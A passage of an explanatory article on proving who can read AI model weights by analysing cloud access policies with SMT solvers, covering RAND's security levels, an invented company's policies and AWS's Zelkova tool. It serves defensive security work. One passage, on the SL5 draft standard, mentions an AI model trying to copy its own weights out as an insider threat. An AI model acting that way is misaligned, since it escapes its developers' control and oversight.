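# Proving Who Can Read AI Model Weights by Analysing Cloud Access Policies

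## How cloud storage decides who may read model weights

Access policy analysis uses mathematical logic to prove who can access data in a cloud service. AI companies can use it to check who can read their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Weights are usually kept in cloud storage as encrypted files, and written policies determine which people and programs may read and decrypt them. Software can translate these policies into logical formulas. A second program, called a solver, then either proves that nobody outside an approved list has access or returns an example of somebody who does.

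### Weights as files

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each weight sets the strength of one connection. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's performance, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the second International AI Safety Report. The result is a set of large files. According to the American research organisation RAND (2024), the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, took up terabytes.

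Companies keep files of that size in object storage, a cloud service that holds each file as an "object" inside a named container called a bucket. Every machine that trains, tests or serves the model has to load the weights, and a bucket lets them all load from one place. This concentration also helps the defender. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which a company can centralise on secured servers, with research know-how, which is spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An access policy can cover the weights in a bucket, but it can do little to protect know-how that people share in conversation.

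A thief who copies the weight files avoids nearly all the expense of making the model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated half a cent or less to run a model on a thousand tokens (fragments of words). To run the copy, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which RAND thought might be inferred from the weights.

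The owner can't undo the theft. A company can cancel a stolen password, but a copy of the weights works wherever somebody has the hardware to run it. A thief could do the same things with the weights as someone who downloads a model that its developer has published. Bengio and colleagues point out that people who have downloaded published weights can keep them, pass them on and remove the model's safeguards, even if hosting sites later take their copies down.

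How often model weights have leaked or been stolen depends on which incidents count. RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly; the models came from Meta and Mistral. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. In November 2026, Fireworks AI, which supplies AI infrastructure to other businesses, updated its account of two break-ins the month before. According to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, a Taiwanese news report, the intruders had accessed incomplete model weights belonging to some customers, although the company's first notice had reported no unauthorised access to customers' models. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes the stolen material more loosely as datasets and other AI-related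 data. Incomplete weights may be of little use to a thief, so the incident probably doesn't count as the theft of a working model.

### Principals, accounts and policies

The largest unit in a cloud service is usually the organisation, which groups a company's accounts. An account holds resources (buckets, encryption keys, machines) and the identities that use them. Companies often split their work over several accounts, for instance one for training and one for serving customers, so that a mistake in one does less damage in the others.

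A principal is an identity that can make a request. In *How permissions and policies provide access management*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the term covers a person or application that has signed in as a user or a role. Policies can also name a whole account, or one of the provider's own services, as a principal. A user normally belongs to one person or program, but a role has no fixed owner. People and programs that take on a role receive temporary credentials and act with the role's permissions until the credentials expire. A thousand training machines may use one role at once, and a policy that names the role applies to all of them.

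Policies are short documents attached to these things. AWS distinguishes nine types, but most of the work falls to a few of them:

- An identity policy belongs to a user or role and lists what that user or role may do.
- A resource policy belongs to a resource, such as a bucket, and lists who may use it. The resource policy of an encryption key has its own name, the key policy.
- An organisation policy sits above individual accounts and caps the permissions inside them.

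The cap never grants anything. If an organisation policy permits reading buckets and no other policy lets a role read a bucket, the role can't read one. Nor does the cap on an account reach outsiders: AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* gives the case of a bucket whose own policy admits users from a company outside the organisation, and the organisation policy on the bucket's account does not restrict them. (That holds for policies that limit principals; AWS has a separate type that limits resources.)

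A role also has a trust policy, a kind of resource policy that lists who may assume the role. It needs this policy because a role is something a principal uses as well as something that acts.

Every policy is a list of statements. Each statement has an effect, either allow or deny, and specifies the principal, action and resource it applies to and, optionally, the conditions under which it applies. An identity policy leaves out the principal, because it can only be the user or role that carries the policy. Conditions can refer to, for example, the network address a request comes from or whether the user signed in with a second factor. An asterisk stands for any sequence of characters, so a single statement can cover every file in a bucket or every bucket in an account.

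### The rule for each request

When a principal tries to read a file, the storage service receives a request. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes what follows. The service first authenticates the principal, meaning that it checks the principal is who it claims to be, though Amazon's storage service, S3, accepts some requests from anonymous users and skips this step for them. It then assembles the details of the request and compares them with the policies that apply. The software that makes this comparison is the authorization engine, and AWS (2025) sets out its rule in three parts:

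1. The engine denies every request by default.
2. An allow statement that matches the request overrides the default.
3. A deny statement that matches the request overrides any number of allows.

Written as a condition on a request *r*, the core of it is:

> allowed(*r*) = (at least one allow statement matches *r*) and (no deny statement matches *r*)

The order of the statements in a policy makes no difference. Suppose a bucket policy allows a role to read every file, and someone adds a statement denying all reads from outside the company's network. The role can then read the files only from inside that network, wherever the new statement appears in the policy. Adding another allow statement would not restore access from outside.

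The engine applies this rule to several policies together, and how they combine depends on whether the principal and the resource are in the same account. Within one account, an allow in either the identity policy or the resource policy is enough for most resources. Across accounts, both policies must allow the request. An identity policy can grant access to an encryption key only if the key policy lets it. Each account's root user, the identity that owns the account, is an exception to the default and has full access from the start. For encryption keys, however, AWS gives even the root user no permissions until a policy grants them.

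### How a solver turns this into a proof

Each of these rules is easy to apply to one request, but a question such as "can anyone else read the weights?" is hard to answer because it covers every request that anyone could make.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that takes a logical formula over strings, numbers and bits and looks for values that make it true. "Satisfiability" is the question of whether such values exist, and the "theories" are the solver's built-in rules for strings, numbers and so on. Given "*n* is a whole number between 4 and 6 and a multiple of 5", the solver returns 5. If *n* must be a multiple of 7 instead, the solver reports that no solution exists. It can do this without trying candidates one by one. For example, infinitely many strings begin with "weights/", but a solver can establish that none of them begins with "logs/" because the first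 letters differ.

To check a claim about access, an analyst asks the solver for a counterexample: a request that the policies allow and the claim forbids. If the solver finds one, it returns the request in full, and this is called a witness. If no solution exists, the claim holds for every request, since

> no *r* has allowed(*r*) and not approved(*r*)

is the same statement as

> for every *r*, if allowed(*r*) then approved(*r*).

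If the solver establishes that no solution exists, that result is the proof. The solver can also run out of time and report "unknown", which leaves open whether a solution exists.

Testing can't prove who can read a file. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues' paper *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* describes a university bucket that holds an exam and its answers. One policy statement allows everybody to read everything in the bucket, and another denies students the answers. A lecturer who tried a handful of requests would see that students can open the exam but not the answers, and that teaching assistants can open both, as intended. But "everybody" includes people with no connection to the university, so they can read the answers too. Testing would reveal this only if the lecturer thought to try a request from an outsider, and a lecturer who had thought of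 outsiders would probably have written the policy differently.

Testing every possible request is also impractical. AWS account numbers have twelve digits, so there are a trillion possible accounts, and a request can come from any of about 4.3 billion addresses under the older internet addressing scheme. At a million tests a second, covering just those combinations for one file would take more than 130 million years, and role names and other conditions multiply the total further. The solver avoids testing individual requests because it works on the constraints in the policies, and a typical policy has few of them. When Backes and colleagues ran a million randomly chosen policy questions through Zelkova, AWS's solver-based analyser, 99% took no more than 160 milliseconds each.

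*Proving security at scale with automated reasoning*, a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's technology chief Werner Vogels, calls the result "provable security". The term slightly overstates the result, because the solver only proves a statement about policies and assumes that the formulas match what the authorization engine does. If they do match, the proof covers all requests, which no amount of sampling could establish.

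### An invented company

The company, accounts and policies in the following example are invented, and the account numbers are shortened to three digits.

Account 111 holds the weights bucket and the encryption key for the files in it. It also has four roles. Inference loads the model to answer customers' requests, Copier copies the weights to other places where the company needs them, Backup makes safety copies of the account's data, and KeyAdmin looks after the encryption key. Account 222 belongs to the research side and has three roles: TrainJob, which runs training, Eval, which tests models, and Deploy, which launches software. These are the policies that bear on the weights:

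| Policy | Belongs to | What it allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bucket policy | Weights bucket, account 111 | Inference, Copier and account 222 as a whole may read objects |
| Key policy | Encryption key, account 111 | Inference, Copier and TrainJob may decrypt; KeyAdmin may edit the key policy |
| Identity policy | Backup, account 111 | Read all buckets; decrypt with all keys |
| Identity policy | TrainJob, account 222 | Read the weights bucket; decrypt with its key |
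| Identity policy | Eval, account 222 | Read the weights bucket |

Anyone who wants usable weights needs permission to read the objects and permission to decrypt them. Inference and Copier get both permissions directly from the policies on the bucket and the key.

The bucket policy's entry for account 222 extends trust to the account, but AWS notes that each identity inside it still needs its own permission. TrainJob and Eval have that permission. Deploy can't read the files because it has no identity policy for the bucket, though an administrator in account 222 could grant it access without changing anything in account 111.

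Backup also can't decrypt the objects in the bucket, although its storage permissions allow it to read them and it has permission to decrypt with all keys. The key policy in the example lacks a statement that AWS includes by default, which names the whole account that owns the key and so lets that account's identity policies grant use of it. Without this statement, according to AWS's *Default key policy*, identity policies that allow access to the key have no effect. Leaving it out is also risky because, if the company deletes the roles that the key policy names, there may be nobody left who can manage the key, and the company then has to ask AWS for help.

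The company's approved set, its written list of principals meant to be able to read the weights, contains Inference, Copier and TrainJob. The claim to prove is that no other principal can both read an object in the weights bucket and decrypt it. KeyAdmin currently fits the claim because it has no permission to decrypt. But it can edit the key policy, and AWS warns that anyone who can do that can give themselves permissions the policy doesn't already contain.

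## Deciding who should be able to read the weights

A solver can check the invented company's claim about its approved set, but not whether Inference, Copier and TrainJob are the right three roles to include. If someone adds Eval to the set by mistake, and Eval later gets permission to decrypt, the proof will still succeed. The company therefore needs a good reason for each role in the set.

Published guidance tends to recommend limiting how many people have access to the weights and what they can do with that access, but the company has to work out for itself which cloud identities should still have access under those limits.

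### RAND's five levels

The most detailed recommendations come from RAND, whose 2024 report on weight security defines five levels by the attackers that a system can probably stop. Each level adds to the measures of the previous ones. The researchers interviewed more than 30 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists. They offer the levels as rough benchmarks rather than a complete standard.

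| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main recommendations on access to the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Give access only to the relevant groups of employees; log which account reads the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Track which people, devices, services and roles have access; often remove permissions that nobody needs |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Cap the number of people with each kind of access; let them reach the weights only through restricted interfaces |
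| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Keep the weights on physically separate systems; use hardware to limit how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keep the weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use; supervise everyone who enters |

A company at SL2 already keeps a record of who has access, but it lists existing permissions and can include the whole development team. RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model, though it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 is the first level at which RAND asks how few people could do the work.

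SL3 is also probably the highest level that an ordinary cloud service can meet. At that level RAND already calls for a cloud network reserved for sensitive data, and machines that aren't shared with other organisations. It suspects that standard cloud services can't meet the storage requirements of SL4, although a more specialised service might. Analysing cloud policies is therefore most useful to companies working at SL3 or below.

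### The limits at SL3

RAND sets three limits at SL3:

- At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts how much data comes out.
- At most 50 people may work with the weights directly on an isolated network.
- At most 20 people may make copies of the weights.

Ordinary use of the model doesn't count towards these limits, since chatbot customers never see the weights. People with access have to renew their permissions periodically. Each deliberate copy of the full weights needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. The limits are round numbers based on expert judgement, and no measurement shows that theft becomes much more likely when a 21st person gets access.

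The limits differ because some kinds of access make theft harder than others. RAND describes three interfaces a company could put between its staff and the weights.

One way to let people use a model without reading its weights is to give them a small set of functions that the security team has reviewed and considers hard to abuse. Customers could have a function that takes in text and returns text. Researchers who train the model further could have two more. One takes an input in numerical form and returns the output of the model's last layer. The other handles gradients, which training uses to adjust the model. It takes the gradients for the last layer and returns those for the input. None of these functions returns any weights, but a careless addition could expose them. For example, if a function returned the single weight at a chosen position, a short script could call it for every position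 and collect the whole model.

Another option is to let researchers run any code they like on a server that releases very little data. RAND gives the example of 400 kilobytes an hour, which comes to about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.35% of a one-terabyte model. It also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte a month, with a hard limit on the number of accounts that have a quota, for example 50.

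A single account would need 1,000 months, more than 80 years, to take out one terabyte, but 50 accounts working together would need only 20 months. A thief might also take only a compressed copy. RAND advises companies to assume that four bits per weight are enough for a usable model, so if the original uses sixteen, the 50 accounts would need only five months. Fifty accounts using their full quotas would take out 60% of the model's size each year, whereas elsewhere RAND suggests a ceiling of about 1% a year for everyone combined. A company with a one-terabyte model would need much smaller quotas, or far fewer of them, to stay under that ceiling.

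The last interface is an isolated network. People can run any code and look at anything, but the computers have no outside connections, and guards keep phones and storage devices from entering or leaving the room. This gives researchers the most freedom but costs more. It works as long as people can't carry much of the model out in their heads or on paper.

### Why the approved set should contain services

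RAND concludes from this that even authorised users should not have direct read access to any copy of the weights, because anyone who can read the files can easily copy them. The 50 people on the isolated network are only a partial exception, since they have nowhere to send a copy. RAND acknowledges that many current practices break this rule. For example, popular software for debugging models and studying how they work internally gives its users the full weights.

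In cloud storage, anyone who can read a file can copy it, because the storage service answers an allowed request by sending the object. A policy can allow or deny that request, but it can't limit a researcher to 400 kilobytes an hour. Anyone who can use a principal with permission to read and decrypt the weights therefore counts among the 20 people who can make copies, whatever they intend to do with the files. The other two limits depend on software or physical barriers between people and the bucket.

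The approved set should therefore consist of roles that services use. In the invented company, Inference qualifies because the serving software loads the weights under that role and customers receive only text. TrainJob can qualify too if researchers submit training jobs and the jobs read the weights. The researchers' accounts then don't need to be in the approved set. Copier is harder to justify because its purpose is to make copies. The company could assign it to a program that waits for the required approvals before copying, so that no employee needs to take on the role.

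Giving the role to a service doesn't by itself make the interface safe. If researchers can submit any code to run as TrainJob, one of them can write a job that uploads the weights elsewhere. At SL3, RAND recommends that at least two people approve every change to sensitive code, which would make such a job harder to add unnoticed.

An interface protects the weights only if nobody can bypass it. Even if a company hardens its serving software, a forgotten permission could let an analyst download the files directly from the bucket. A policy proof that only the company's approved service roles can read and decrypt the objects rules out such direct access for that bucket.

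### How small the set should be

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless companies cut the number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

The argument for a small number is that each person with access might steal the weights, or might fall for a trick or give in to a threat. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance per year of helping a thief, willingly or not. With *n* people, the chance that at least one of them does so is

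> 1 − 0.999ⁿ

That is about 2% a year for 20 people and 9.5% for 100. The real chances are unknown, and they aren't independent if a foreign intelligence service is working through the staff list. But the risk still grows with the number of people, almost in proportion while it is small.

However, training a frontier model takes a lot of people. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for the safety of very capable AI, Shah, Irpan and colleagues note that many people end up with access to the weights because many teams collect data and train the model. Removing access for most of them could slow the work considerably if they have no other way to do their jobs.

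Suppose instead that every copy needs two people, and that any two people on a list of 100 can approve each other's requests. If each person still has a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping a thief in a given year, the probability that at least two of them do so is about 0.5%, compared with 2% for 20 people who can each act alone. A company might therefore gain more from a two-person rule than from cutting its list from 100 people to 20, provided that nobody can get around the rule.

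The experts may also have meant different things by "access". A limit in the low tens looks achievable if it covers only people who can take a full copy without anyone else's help, but probably not if it covers everyone who experiments on a large model. RAND argues that restricted interfaces ease the trade-off considerably, because researchers can keep working on a model that they can't download. That argument won't persuade everyone, since the experts also disagreed about limits on outgoing data. Some considered these limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would badly disrupt legitimate use and fail to stop theft.

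### Later standards and company commitments

More recent guidance has moved away from fixed numbers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a preliminary standard for the highest of the five levels. It sets no maximum number of people with access to the weights, even though it is meant to defend against attackers comparable to a thousand experts who spend years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion.

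Instead, they would have the company assign one of five sensitivity levels to every job. The highest is for weight custodians, who receive the most thorough vetting and monitoring. The company decides which critical operations need two people's approval, and at least one custodian must take part when the operation involves the weights. Only custodians may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

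Thiergart and colleagues also restrict which programs can reach the weights. They place the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated single-site networks with a physical limit on outgoing data. An enclave blocks all software except programs that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and run code interactively inside it. Like the approved set for a bucket, this is a general ban with a list of exceptions, but the list contains programs.

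That makes sense for the kind of company Thiergart and colleagues expect, where AI systems carry out much of the research. Those systems would write and run their experiments outside the enclaves, in confined environments with few privileges. In the cloud, an AI research agent would be another principal that should not be in the approved set. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat, but they leave measures specific to that threat for future versions.

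According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier AI organisations doesn't meet the SL5 standard, and on the present path AI may well automate AI research before it does.

Google DeepMind's approach is closer to ordinary corporate security. Shah and colleagues start from least privilege, which means giving people access only when they need it and only for as long as they do. A dedicated team continuously checks who has access to which part of the system and how they use it, partly to find permissions it can remove. They also want to limit the number of people who can "unilaterally access model weights", but don't give a figure. The word "unilaterally" leaves room for a larger group whose members can't act alone.

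In an October 2023 statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said that it didn't distribute the weights of unreleased models outside OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. An analyst could turn this into a claim that only accounts belonging to OpenAI or Microsoft can read the files. Proving this would be useful, but the claim would still be true if every employee of both companies had access.

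Some commitments refer to the five levels. One version of the *Safety Security Framework* from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, requires security that meets at least the goals of SL3. That version and the August 2025 version both include encrypting unreleased weights and limiting unmonitored internal access. A company could satisfy those two measures with many different approved sets.

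A separate RAND report, on the role of the US government, describes companies' approaches as inconsistent and questions whether self-regulation is adequate, but also warns that overly strict requirements could hold back innovation. A general rule would also be difficult to write. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, points out that security controls can be extremely complex and depend on details of implementation. A limit of 20, for example, would mean little in law unless the law also specified whether to count people, accounts or roles, and whether to include a person who can use the weights only through a restricted interface.

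Confidential computing, which shields data inside a protected part of a processor while the processor works on it, would change what an approved set contains. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each backed it. In RAND's recommended arrangement for SL4, the decryption key never leaves the protected part, and only audited, signed code can run there. An administrator with every permission on the storage would then get only encrypted files.

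All these access rules call for limits, reviews or technical barriers. RAND's rules for SL3, the identity and access rules of Shah and colleagues and the draft by Thiergart and colleagues don't require a company to prove that nobody else has access. Gekker and colleagues come closer to calling for proof. They asked experts from industry, government and civil society to rank priorities for AI security, and "formal verification of security properties" came ninth in importance. By this they mean provable mechanisms that prevent specific dangerous actions by AI systems, such as sending out data without permission.

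The experts, who also considered how hard each priority would be, did not rank formal verification among the ten most cost-effective. That is understandable for such a broad goal, because proving what an AI agent can do involves far more than proving what a few policies allow. The low ranking is weak evidence about access policies, where solvers already answer most questions in a fraction of a second.

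### Turning a limit into a claim

A solver can check the company's policies to prove that no principal outside the approved set can read and decrypt the weights. Because the set has three members, this also proves that at most three principals can. The solver can't check the claim "at most 20 people can copy the weights" as stated, because the policies deal with principals and requests and don't record how many people can use each role.

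Limiting how many principals have access doesn't ensure that they are the right ones. If TrainJob loses permission to decrypt and Eval gains it, three principals still have access, so a check that only counts them will pass even though Eval shouldn't be one of them. A list of approved principals is also easier to check, because the solver can disprove it by finding one unlisted principal with access, whereas to disprove "at most three" it has to find four different principals with access. A company that wants a numerical limit should therefore write a list no longer than the limit and prove that nobody else has access.

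This still counts roles, and RAND's limits count people. Suppose that no employee can take on Inference, 12 can take on Copier and 30 can take on TrainJob, with five people able to use both. The number of people who can get the weights is

> 12 + 30 − 5 = 37

The company's list has three names, but nearly twice as many people have access as the limit of 20 allows. Principals can also outnumber people, since one engineer who can use all three roles adds three principals but only one person.

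The number of people with access can also change while the proof stays valid. If an administrator lets 500 more engineers take on TrainJob, the same three roles can read and decrypt the weights, so the solver will still confirm the claim about the bucket and the key. To enforce a limit on people, the company has to prove that no role outside the list has access and then count everyone who can take on a listed role. That count depends partly on the roles' trust policies.

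## Testing a single policy for outside access

The bucket policy is a good place to start, because users from other companies' accounts can't read the weights unless it admits them.

To prove that a policy doesn't allow outside access, an analyst needs a formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. The best-documented way to write one comes from Zelkova, AWS's policy analyser, which Backes and colleagues described in 2018.

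### From policy to formula

Zelkova's formulas have variables for the principal, action and resource of a request, and further variables for the details that conditions refer to. Each statement in a policy becomes a test on these variables:

> statement = (the principal matches an entry on the statement's list) and (the action matches an entry) and (the resource matches an entry) and (every condition holds)

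A request has to match only one entry on a list, so adding principals to an allow statement can let more people in. Zelkova then combines the statements by the authorization engine's rule, so the formula for the whole policy is true when at least one allow statement matches the request and no deny statement does.

The invented company's bucket policy has one allow statement and no deny statements. Suppose each principal's name consists of its account and role, as in "111/Inference". GetObject is AWS's name for the action of reading an object. The formula is then

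> *B* = (principal = "111/Inference" or principal = "111/Copier" or principal begins with "222/") and action = "GetObject" and resource begins with "weights/"

The formula stays this short no matter how many files the bucket holds or how many roles account 222 has. If the company added a statement denying Eval all access, this would add only `and not (principal = "222/Eval")` to the formula.

### Wildcards, addresses and missing details

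If a pattern contains one or two asterisks, Zelkova translates it into simple constraints on the beginning, end or contents of a string. For example, "weights/\*.bin" becomes the constraints that the string begins with "weights/" and ends with ".bin". Zelkova also adds a constraint to prevent these pieces from overlapping. Without it, "abc" would wrongly match "ab\*bc", because it begins with "ab" and ends with "bc" even though it has only one b.

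This method doesn't work for patterns with three asterisks. The string "acbd" begins with "a", contains "b" and "c", and ends with "d", but it doesn't match "a\*b\*c\*d" because the letters are in the wrong order. Zelkova translates such patterns into regular expressions, a more general notation that keeps the pieces in order. It also uses regular expressions for the question mark, which stands for exactly one character, and for policies that compare the same value both with and without regard to capitalization.

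An internet address of the older kind is a 32-bit number, usually written as four numbers from 0 to 255. A policy can admit a range of addresses such as 11.22.33.0/24, where "/24" means that only the first 24 bits have to match. Zelkova tests this with a bit mask, which sets the other eight bits to zero before the comparison:

> (address AND 255.255.255.0) = 11.22.33.0

The mask for the range 11.22.0.0/16 is 255.255.0.0. A solver can use these two formulas to prove that every address in the first range is also in the second. Replacing the wider range with the narrower one in an allow statement therefore can't let in anyone new.

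Some requests lack a detail that a condition refers to. For example, a request sent over the public internet doesn't carry the name of a private cloud network. AWS calls these details context keys, and Zelkova represents each with two variables, one for whether the request has the key and one for the key's value. An ordinary condition tests both:

> network exists and network = "vpc-1"

This matches the documentation, in which AWS treats a missing key as a mismatch. But some operators have names ending in "IfExists", and these test the value only when there is one:

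> if network exists, then network = "vpc-1"

A request without the key satisfies this formula, so the condition doesn't stop it.

The qualifier ForAllValues can have the same effect. It is meant for keys that can hold several values, such as a list of labels, and requires every value in the request to match one in the policy. A request with no values for that key passes because there are none that could fail to match.

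Backes and colleagues show the consequences with two policies for a message queue. Both let anyone send a message if it comes from a source called "mytopic". The policy with an ordinary condition keeps the queue closed to the world, but the one with ForAllValues lets anyone send a message by leaving the source key out of the request. Zelkova's built-in check correctly reports the first queue as closed and the second as open.

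AWS's *Single-valued vs. multivalued context keys* now advises caution with ForAllValues in allow statements and notes that an empty value also passes the test. The remedy is to add a condition that requires the key to exist.

### Writing the claim as a second policy

The solver also needs the claim as a formula. With Zelkova, an analyst can write the claim as a second policy that serves as an upper bound, meaning the real policy may allow only requests that the second policy also allows. The analyst then needs only the policy language.

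In the invented company, the claim that nobody outside accounts 111 and 222 can read the weights becomes a policy with two allow statements:

1. Any principal in account 111 or 222 may read objects.
2. Anybody may do anything except read objects.

The company uses this policy only for comparison and never attaches it to a bucket, so the second statement doesn't grant anyone access. That statement restricts the comparison to reading. Without it, a bucket policy that let a partner company upload files would fail the test, even though the claim doesn't cover uploads.

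If *U* is the formula for the bound, the claim holds when *B* implies *U*. The solver therefore looks for a request that satisfies

> *B* and not *U*

Every request that satisfies *B* is a read request, and *U* excludes a read request only if the principal is outside both accounts. But *B* also requires the principal to be 111/Inference, 111/Copier or a name beginning with "222/". No name can meet both requirements, so the solver reports that there is no solution, which proves the claim.

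A stricter bound, which lets only Inference, Copier and TrainJob read objects, gives a different result. The solver now finds a witness:

> principal = "222/Eval", action = "GetObject", resource = "weights/part-001"

The check could also return "222/x", a role that doesn't exist, because the bucket policy accepts any name in account 222. Whether a role in that account can read the files also depends on the role's identity policy, which the check doesn't examine.

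Reversing the comparison can show that a policy isn't too strict. If a policy that lets Inference read the weights implies *B*, the bucket policy still gives Inference the access it needs. Backes and colleagues report that GuardDuty, AWS's threat detection service, uses Zelkova this way to check that a new customer has given it the permissions it needs.

In 2018 Zelkova reported only whether one policy was less permissive than another, more permissive, equivalent or incomparable. The solvers could produce a concrete request as a witness, but Zelkova didn't yet show it to users. Backes and colleagues planned to add this because such an example helps users understand why a check failed.

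### A faulty condition

Suppose an engineer notices that the bucket policy trusts all of account 222 and tries to tighten it. The new version lets everybody read the weights on condition that the requester's full name, which AWS supplies in a key called PrincipalArn, is 111/Inference, 111/Copier or 222/TrainJob. Those are the three roles in the approved set. However, the engineer has added ForAllValues to the condition, so the formula is

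> *V* = action = "GetObject" and resource begins with "weights/" and (if PrincipalArn exists, then PrincipalArn is one of the three names)

When the solver compares *V* with the original bound *U*, it returns this witness:

> principal = anonymous, action = "GetObject", resource = "weights/part-001", PrincipalArn is missing

Anonymous requests don't have a PrincipalArn, so they pass the condition. The Cloud Security Alliance poses almost the same policy as a puzzle, but its version lets anyone on the internet upload files to the bucket. The engineer at the invented company wanted to exclude Eval but instead let strangers past the bucket policy, though they still lack permission to decrypt the files.

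If the engineer removes ForAllValues or adds a condition requiring PrincipalArn to exist, the witness disappears. The repaired policy also meets the stricter bound, because it allows only the three approved roles.

An analyst has to make sure that a witness is a request somebody could send. If the formula treats the principal and PrincipalArn as unrelated variables, the solver might return a request from a signed-in user in account 333 with no PrincipalArn. AWS adds that key whenever a user has signed in, so it would never produce such a request. The formula needs a constraint linking the two variables. This false witness would have pointed to a real fault, but others could send the company looking for a problem that doesn't exist.

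### What counts as public

AWS automatically runs one check of this kind for its customers. Block Public Access, a feature of its storage service, rejects a bucket policy that would make the bucket public. It has been on by default for new buckets since April 2023. Customers don't have to tell AWS whom they trust, so AWS needs a definition of "public" that works for all of them.

According to AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage*, S3 treats a policy as public by default. It treats the policy as non-public only if the policy limits access to fixed values, without wildcards or variables, for at least one of a set of keys. These keys include principals, accounts, private networks and address ranges.

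Somebody controls the value of each of these keys. AWS's *Understanding S3 Block Public Access* gives the example of a policy with six restrictions. The user must be called Alice, have a label for the finance department, belong to some organisation, sign in with a second factor, use an encrypted connection and come from a particular private address. The policy is still public, because anybody can create a user called Alice in their own account and meet the other five restrictions. A policy that admits everyone in one named organisation isn't public, even if the organisation has hundreds of thousands of users.

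*Block Public Access* (2020) calls the property that the tool verifies "trust safety". To save time, the tool reduces each policy to a much smaller one that covers only access by untrusted principals, and the solver searches the smaller policy.

Address ranges don't fit this definition easily. A large company may own millions of addresses, so a policy that admits them all isn't necessarily public. But a policy could list hundreds of large ranges that together cover the whole internet. D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024) explain in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* that AWS therefore set a limit. The tool removes the parts of a policy that concern trusted principals, and treats the policy as public if what remains admits more than 2²⁴ addresses, or about 16.8 million. That is the size of a "/8" range, the largest block that D'Antoni and colleagues expect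 a single organisation to own.

Checking this limit is hard because an SMT solver looks for one solution and doesn't count how many there are. Asking it for 16.8 million solutions one after another would take far too long, and the specialised programs that do count solutions can't handle all the constraints in AWS policies. D'Antoni and colleagues avoid the problem by sorting addresses into groups that the policy treats alike. One of their examples has these rules:

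- Alice may connect from 14.0.0.0/7, which covers every address beginning with 14 or 15.
- Bob may connect from 20.0.0.0/7, which covers every address beginning with 20 or 21.
- Nobody may connect from an address beginning with 14.

The relevant groups are the addresses beginning with 14, those beginning with 15, and those beginning with 20 or 21. The solver has to test only one address from each group, since the result is the same for the rest. It finds that the policy excludes the first group and admits the other two, which contain

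> 2²⁴ + 2²⁵ = 50,331,648

addresses, so the policy is public. The method can put all the tests and the sum into a single formula. Most real policies need very few groups: the average in their evaluation was 1.1 and the maximum nine.

For model weights, "not public" is a weak guarantee. If an administrator types 223 instead of 222 in the bucket policy, the policy gives a stranger's account access but still isn't public, because 223 is a fixed account number. A policy that admits anyone from 16 million IP addresses can also count as not public. The company needs its own bound that names the accounts or roles it trusts, and should treat Block Public Access as a safeguard against the worst mistakes.

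### How long the checks take

Deciding whether one policy implies another can be very hard because of the wildcards. Backes and colleagues classify the problem as PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a method that solves all such problems quickly.

Solvers sometimes fail on questions that are easy for a person. Any string that matches "ab\*b\*b\*b" also matches "a\*b\*b\*b", since the second pattern requires one fewer b. In tests by Backes and colleagues, two widely used solvers, CVC4 and Microsoft's Z3, failed to prove this.

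Zelkova therefore gives each question to several solvers at once and takes the first answer. In 2018 it used Z3, CVC4 and Z3Automata, an extension of Z3 that Amazon built for regular expressions. On a million questions that had a solution, Z3 was fastest about 960,000 times, CVC4 about 40,000 times and Z3Automata 525 times. Z3Automata was still worth running because it was often fastest on questions that the other two never finished.

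The figure of 160 milliseconds for 99% of questions also dates from 2018. D'Antoni and colleagues later timed the check for public access on 700,000 policies that contain addresses. By then the solvers were CVC4, its successor cvc5, Z3 and the newer nfa2sat. Half of the checks took no more than 3 milliseconds, and 90% took no more than 21. Depending on how the formula was written, 7 or 13 checks exceeded AWS's three-second limit. These results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because they cover a single type of question, but they suggest that hard cases are rare in practice.

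The number of queries has also grown. In 2018 Zelkova answered between a few million and tens of millions a day. Amazon Science's *A decade of mathematical certainty*, published in 2026, reports billions a day across all the services of Amazon's Automated Reasoning Group, not only Zelkova.

### Whether a proof is necessary

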